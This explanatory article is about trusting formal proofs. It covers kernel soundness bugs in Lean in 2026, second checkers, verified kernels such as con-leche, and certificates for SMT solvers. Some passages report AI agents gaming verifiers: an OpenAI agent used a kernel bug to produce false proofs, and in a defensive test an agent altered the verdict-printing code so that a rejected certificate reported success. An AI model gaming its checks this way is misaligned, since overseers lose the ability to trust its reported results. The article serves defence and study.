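> On 5 December 2026, our platform team rebuilt commit 4e1b… in a sandbox, and Lean 4.36.0 and nanoda 0.4.19 accepted the proof that `readItem` never reads outside its buffer. The proof applies to a single-threaded model with unlimited index values and uses only Lean's standard axioms.

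If nanoda had timed out, the sentence would read "Lean's kernel accepted the proof, but nanoda neither accepted nor rejected it within six hours."

### When a change requires a new check

A check applies to the exact files in its record. Whether a later change calls for a new one depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The verified code, or a definition in the statement | Review of the statement, and the whole check |
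| Only the proof | The check, but not the review of the statement |
| A comment, or a file that the theorem does not use | Nothing, if the export's hash is the same |
| The compiler that builds the finished program | The whole check if the theorem is about the executable, nothing if it is about the source code |
| The Lean release that the project uses | The build, the axiom list and the check |
| A fix for a soundness bug in a kernel | The replay, with the fixed kernel and the stored export |

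After a small change to a large project, the recipient can save time by running `lean4checker` without `--fresh` on the affected modules. This assumes the other modules are correct, so the recipient should run a full check before a release.

The most dangerous change is one that the proof files do not reflect. Suppose `readItem` is a Lean copy of a C function, and a developer edits the C version. The Lean files stay the same, so every check still passes, but the theorem now describes a function that the company no longer uses. The record should also contain the hash of the C file. An automated test can compare that hash with the current file's hash and, if they differ, block a release until someone updates the Lean copy and repeats the check.

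## When the proof checker itself may be wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and the external kernel nanoda accepted it. It was still invalid, because each kernel had a bug that made it accept an invalid part of the disproof.

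On the Xena blog, Buzzard accepts neither the view that Lean-checked results are definitely correct nor the view that a check is weak evidence because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more. The strength of the evidence depends largely on whether the proof's author was looking for such a bug and whether another checker would have rejected the proof.

### What an accepted proof still rests on

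If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, even a flawless kernel would accept false theorems. Mathematicians have good reasons to think it doesn't. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Carneiro later showed that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with any finite number of these cardinals is. But that proof concerned an older version of Lean, and Carneiro warns that it does not carry over directly to Lean 4, which extended the logic.

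Trusting a safety theorem requires a weaker assumption about the logic than trusting many other theorems does. If `readItem_safe` were false, some buffer and index would lead to an out-of-range read, and a short calculation would show it. Lean's logic can prove the result of any such calculation, so it would prove both the theorem and a counterexample. The theorem must therefore be true as long as the logic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) contrasts this with theorems of other forms, such as one stating that a program terminates on every input, which need the logic to be sound, a stronger condition. But consistency is itself an unproved claim that something bad never happens, namely that no proof ever ends in a contradiction, so a safety proof always depends on another safety claim.

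The kernel's code has a worse record than the logic. Carneiro recounts that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 kept a C++ kernel but added fast arithmetic on large numbers, a built-in way to read the fields of a structure, and nested inductive types (data types that contain themselves inside other types, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees). These additions introduced soundness bugs, and the faults of summer 2026 include at least one connected with each addition.

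The kernel is also a compiled program. Even with correct source code, it can give a wrong result if the compiler mistranslates it, the runtime (the support code that manages memory while a program runs) corrupts its data, or the operating system or processor fails. Repeating the check on another computer guards against random hardware errors but not against a fault in the runtime, because the runtime comes with the program.

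### How the Collatz proof got through

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel did not type-check one part of the definition when it processed certain nested inductive types. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been available for about a week, but the Collatz proof was checked with the version from before the fix. The proof passed both checkers because the old nanoda happened to accept the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

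Kumar had produced the proof with help from an AI model. He believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, which would explain why several people found them at about the same time.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. In the release notes, Lean (2026) also urges anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda.

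An ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end catches the faulty definition. A metaprogram, which is Lean code that builds definitions and passes them straight to the kernel, could bypass that check. De Moura calls proposals to restrict metaprograms misguided, because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or alter the program's memory. Neither route goes through the front end, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

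People will scrutinize a disproof of a famous conjecture even if proof kernels accept it. But a false proof that a parser never reads outside its buffer would look like thousands of true ones, so recipients of software proofs cannot count on a false result looking implausible.

### The other faults of 2026

The Collatz bug was one of several in the kernel. Six days before fixing it, the developers fixed another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found six more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. The release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) classify three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible soundness bug. Only one of the three could get past Comparator when Comparator ran without an external kernel.

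Selsam then reported three more soundness bugs in Lean, which the developers fixed in a patch on 21 August. A second postmortem, on this hunt for kernel bugs, followed on 24 August. Work with Claude also turned up seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026.

| Version or date | Kind of fault | Found by | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in April | Runtime: a size calculation wraps around, so a buffer is too small | A Claude agent testing lean-zip | Fuzzing with memory-error detectors |
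| Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel: missing check on one kind of definition | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Checking the exported proof in a separate process |
| Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | Kernel: missing type check in nested data types (the Collatz bug) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Current versions of nanoda |
| Lean 4.33.0, 10 August | Kernel: three soundness bugs in how it tracks modules, names and levels of types | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | nanoda |
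| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel: stored answers made a result depend on the order of earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel: wrong answer about whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean. Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Runtime: a counter overflows and corrupts memory | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |
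| Lean 4.34.0, 14 September | Compiled code: a string function differs from its definition | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | The list of axioms |

The August patch also dealt with a problem in GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can lead Lean to unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions. According to the patch notes (Lean, 2026), a kernel that does not depend on GMP would catch the error. Everyone who used those releases was therefore trusting faulty code written outside the Lean project.

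The three soundness bugs from August all require deliberately constructed input, so an honest author is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. Lean (2026) concludes that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who only check their own work. However, an AI system optimised against the checker may find such a bug. In August, an OpenAI agent used the bug in the stored answers to produce two distinct false proofs.

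#### Faults outside the kernel

Three faults in the table are outside the kernel's code, two of them in Lean's runtime. The counter overflow could corrupt the official kernel's memory while it was checking a proof. The overflow from the lean-zip study is the same kind of wrap-around mistake as the one in `readNext`. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the lean-zip overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so any Lean program that allocates an array of bytes. The agent found it by running the finished program, and rechecking lean-zip's proofs would not have revealed it.

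A compiler bug can allow a false theorem to be proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that extracts part of a string. For some extreme inputs, the function's definition in Lean's logic gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, and from it any theorem, while Lean's editor showed the usual check marks.

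The false proof relied on `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds its result as an axiom, and not on a mistake in the kernel. That axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms, and Comparator would have rejected the proof if set to permit only the three standard ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that earlier faults in Lean's compiled code had also led to proofs of `False` through this tactic. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

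A mismatch between a definition and its compiled code matters for software even if the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected, because the theorem is about the definition and the user runs the compiled code.

### Smaller kernels or more of them

Paulson and de Moura draw different lessons from the Collatz case. Two days after the fix, Paulson repeated that no independent checker was known to have caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Paulson compares storing proof objects for a second checker to towing a spare car that also fails to start.

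Paulson's preferred remedy is a smaller logic. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic, which assumes only a few principles. Their developers construct recursive data types and recursive functions from those principles, outside the kernel. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction makes a definition fail and cannot make a false theorem pass. Lean and Rocq build these features into the kernel, where a mistake can allow a false theorem to pass. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and says that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, though still few.

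De Moura replies, in effect, that the second checker worked as intended. The false proof relied on two distinct bugs in two programs, and the current version of nanoda rejected it. The Lean project also runs the Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, and its developers have added the Collatz exploit to the site's tests.

The evidence from August contradicts Paulson's claim about the record. Nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted, including both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. But bug hunters had built these proofs as test cases, and nobody has reported a second kernel exposing a false proof that users had believed. Extra kernels can therefore stop false proofs, but nobody knows how often they have been needed.

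Paulson's argument about the size of the logic has held up better. The Collatz bug was in the handling of nested data types, and the stored-answers exploit produced a faulty rule for recursion. Paulson also traces a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to pattern matching in recursive functions. A HOL kernel has none of these features. But it depends on a compiler and a runtime, which can also have faults, and the number of known bugs depends partly on how hard people have looked. The AI searches of 2026 described here concentrated on Lean and Rocq, so they don't provide a fair comparison with HOL.

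The two remedies are also available to different people. The producer chooses the logic, usually long before anyone else sees the proof. A recipient of a Lean proof cannot turn it into a HOL Light proof, but can check it with another kernel the same day.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a given false proof. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that both accept the proof is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

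Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that the other shares, such as a misunderstanding of the same rule. Whenever that cause is present, both fail together:

```
shared cause:       0.1 × 0.001     = 0.0001
separate causes:    (0.9 × 0.001)²  = 0.00000081
both accept:        about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
```

Almost the whole risk now comes from the shared cause. Further checkers that share it barely change the result, however reliable they otherwise are. Reducing the overlap works better:

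| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both accept the false proof |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

The 2026 record gives a rough idea of how often Lean's official kernel and nanoda share bugs. According to Lean's developers, nanoda shared one of seven soundness bugs in the table, the wrong answer about propositions. The seven are the Collatz bug, the three from OpenAI's first search and the three from August. At that rate, the chance that both accept would be about 1 in 7,000. Seven bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the two programs don't fail independently, even though different people wrote them in different languages.

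Lean4lean's code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it inherited the Collatz bug. Running it alongside the official kernel therefore adds little protection against mistakes of that kind. Yet Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug about propositions, which nanoda shared. A recipient who ran only nanoda or only lean4lean alongside the official kernel would have been exposed to one of the two bugs, but a recipient who ran current versions of both would probably have been warned of either.

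#### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

These probabilities mean something different for an honest producer than for a system that searches for weaknesses. The proof in the earlier example was 94.7% likely to be valid. If any error in it would be an ordinary mistake, a single kernel that misses one false proof in 1,000 leaves a risk of about 1 in 19,000 that the proof is invalid but accepted. A second kernel with a 10% overlap lowers that risk to about 1 in 190,000. Both risks are much smaller than the 10% chance in that example that the statement is wrong. Adding kernels doesn't help with a wrong statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), six kernels accepted a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture.

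Searching through many proof attempts makes it more likely that a faulty one will be accepted. As calculated earlier, 1,000 attempts to prove a false statement have a 63% chance of getting past a single check at least once. With two kernels whose errors overlap by 10%, the chance is still nearly 10%. With two fully independent kernels, it would be 0.1%.

Even that last figure is too optimistic when someone knows the checkers' bugs. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, rather than exploiting a shared cause. Once somebody knows a bug in each checker, it no longer matters how rarely random proofs trigger those bugs. Protection against a deliberate attempt depends on how many separate checkers the proof has to pass and whether all of them have their latest fixes.

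### Kernels with proofs of their own

Developers can also prove that a kernel is correct. Carneiro argues that testing helps mostly with frequent and harmless bugs, because a soundness bug usually occurs in a case the developer never thought of. A proof about the kernel has to cover those cases too.

De Moura describes con-leche as the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of its consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all the accepted definitions and theorems can be interpreted as true statements about sets. `False` has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. A bug like the one behind the Collatz case would have made the theorem false.

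| Kernel | What its theorem says | What the theorem assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, in Lean | Whatever it accepts has a model in set theory | That this set theory is consistent, and that Lean's compiler and runtime work |
| con-ron, in Rust | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm | The same set theory, the Rust compiler, and the tool that translates Rust into Lean |
| lean4lean, in Lean | Parts of it agree with a formal account of Lean's logic | Inductive types (as of August 2026), and Lean's compiler and runtime |
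| Candle, a version of HOL Light | Whatever it accepts is true in a model of higher-order logic | A strong enough set theory, and a model of the processor |

Con-leche's proof has to assume something about set theory. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so any such proof needs an assumption from outside the logic. The result removes the concern about programming mistakes but does not reduce doubt about the logic.

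The proof also concerns con-leche's source code, which Lean's compiler turns into a program that runs on Lean's runtime. The official kernel uses the same runtime, so a fault like the counter overflow could affect both. To address this, Breitner created con-ron by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. The Rust compiler has faults too. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found a bug in it that was more than seven years old. But de Moura's argument requires only that Lean and Rust do not have the same fault in the same place.

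Lean4lean's proof is unfinished. De Moura wrote in August that its developers would have found the inherited Collatz bug once they tried to verify that part, and in October he expected them to finish within a few months. The work has already exposed a mistake in mathematics that people had checked only by hand. Carneiro's earlier paper on Lean's logic claimed to prove that an expression has essentially only one type, but one of the technical lemmas was wrong, so the claim is now a conjecture. The checker's correctness depends on some form of this conjecture, though the logic's consistency does not.

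Candle's verification extends down to the machine code, further than that of the Lean kernels. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so users don't have to trust the compiler separately. Paulson calls Candle the "ultimate" choice for soundness. However, it checks HOL Light proofs and can't check proofs written in Lean.

#### Whether the official kernel can vouch for con-leche

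Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This looks circular, because doubts about the official kernel are the reason for using con-leche.

The argument isn't circular, because it relies on the official kernel for much less. With con-leche, the kernel only has to have been right about one particular proof, instead of having to reject every false proof anyone will ever submit, including ones that a search has fitted to its bugs. For con-leche to accept a false theorem through a programming mistake, its consistency proof would have to be invalid, and the official kernel would have to have missed that. The known kernel bugs need specially constructed input, so Claude's proof would have had to contain such input, either by accident or because a search had found it.

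Anyone can also examine the proof about con-leche, which is public and doesn't change with each new submission. Checking it with nanoda, which doesn't share code with the official kernel or use Lean's runtime, strengthens the argument. Checking it only with con-leche would be circular, since a faulty con-leche might accept a faulty proof about itself.

People still have to read con-leche's theorem and judge whether it states what they need, as with any other proof, but only once for all the proofs that con-leche will check. They also have to redo con-leche's own proof whenever con-leche changes. Lean's developers are currently simplifying the official kernel, and Breitner is making the matching changes in con-leche and repairing its proof as they go.

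### Verifiers that rely on a solver

The recipient of a Dafny, Verus or SPARK proof must also trust the solver and the translation of the program into formulas, because normally no kernel checks the result.

A solver's positive answers are easy to check, because it can show the values that make the formula true. When it reports that no solution exists, which is the answer that a safety proof needs, there is nothing to look at. Philipp therefore had AI agents extend the solver Z3 so that it writes a certificate for each such answer. A certificate is a list of small steps that ends in a contradiction. Here is one for a formula with four parts, where `x` and `y` can each be true or false:

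```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
5.  x                -- from 1 and 2
6.  contradiction    -- from 5, 3 and 4
```

To check line 5, suppose that `x` is false. Then line 1 makes `y` true and line 2 fails, so `x` must be true. But then line 3 makes `y` true and line 4 fails, which is the contradiction. Each new line lists the earlier lines it uses, so the checker never has to search, which keeps it small enough for agents to prove it correct.

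Most certificates have two such checkers. Isabelle generates one from a verified definition, and the other is a faster Rust program that agents verified with Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so Philipp also collected every answer Z3 gave while Verus verified the checkers, and had those answers checked. As with con-leche, this isn't circular because the Isabelle checker doesn't depend on Verus.

The method worked for all 3,726 formulas from 20 Verus projects, three of which were the checkers themselves. Checking the formulas took about as long as the original verification, 1,345 seconds against 1,405. The other 17 projects were examples from an earlier tutorial and probes an agent wrote to survey Verus's features before the design of the certificates began, so the result doesn't predict how the method will do on other software. If a formula uses a feature the checkers don't support, they report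 "not certified", which reduces coverage but not safety.

#### Faults in solvers and in their checkers

The work showed that it is reasonable to distrust solvers. Philipp reports soundness faults in five of them. Four, including Z3 in its default configuration, returned "no solution" for formulas or logic programs that have one. None of these faults affected the project's formulas, but another user might have relied on a wrong answer.

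The fifth solver, Sundance, ignored some commands in its input and solved a different problem. Philipp's verified checker accepted its certificate, which was valid but did not apply to the problem the user had posed. A checker therefore has to read the original problem and confirm that the certificate refers to it. Comparator does this for Lean by comparing the proved theorem with the recipient's own copy.

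A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Three existing certificate checkers, which many researchers use, accepted false proofs that solvable formulas had no solutions. The verified checkers rejected them all. Philipp reported the new faults to the developers on 18 November 2026, and within three days the Z3 project had closed all three reports it received, two of them with a fix.

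#### What the certificates do not cover

Philipp's project lists what a user still has to trust: Isabelle's kernel and the program that turns its definitions into code, several compilers, the parsers that read the input, the specifications, and the few lines that print the verdict. In a test of the project's defences, an agent altered the printing code so that it could report success for a rejected certificate, and the altered program still passed verification. The project now compares that code with a stored hash and rejects any change.

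The list also includes the front end of Verus, which translates Rust through several intermediate languages. Philipp's validator checks only the next step, from the last of these languages to the solver's formula. Three known bugs in the Verus version that the project used let an ordinary program pass with a false claim about what it does. A certificate cannot reveal these bugs because the formula that Verus produces in these cases really has no solution, even though it is the wrong formula for the program.

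Philipp planted 500 small bugs in verified code and found no sign that the later translation steps were faulty, but acknowledges that this experiment does not test the front end directly. To remove the front end from the trusted computing base, someone would have to write a formal definition of what Verus's version of Rust means and check each translation against it. Until then, a recipient of a Verus proof with certificates doesn't have to trust the solver but still has to trust the translation from the source code.
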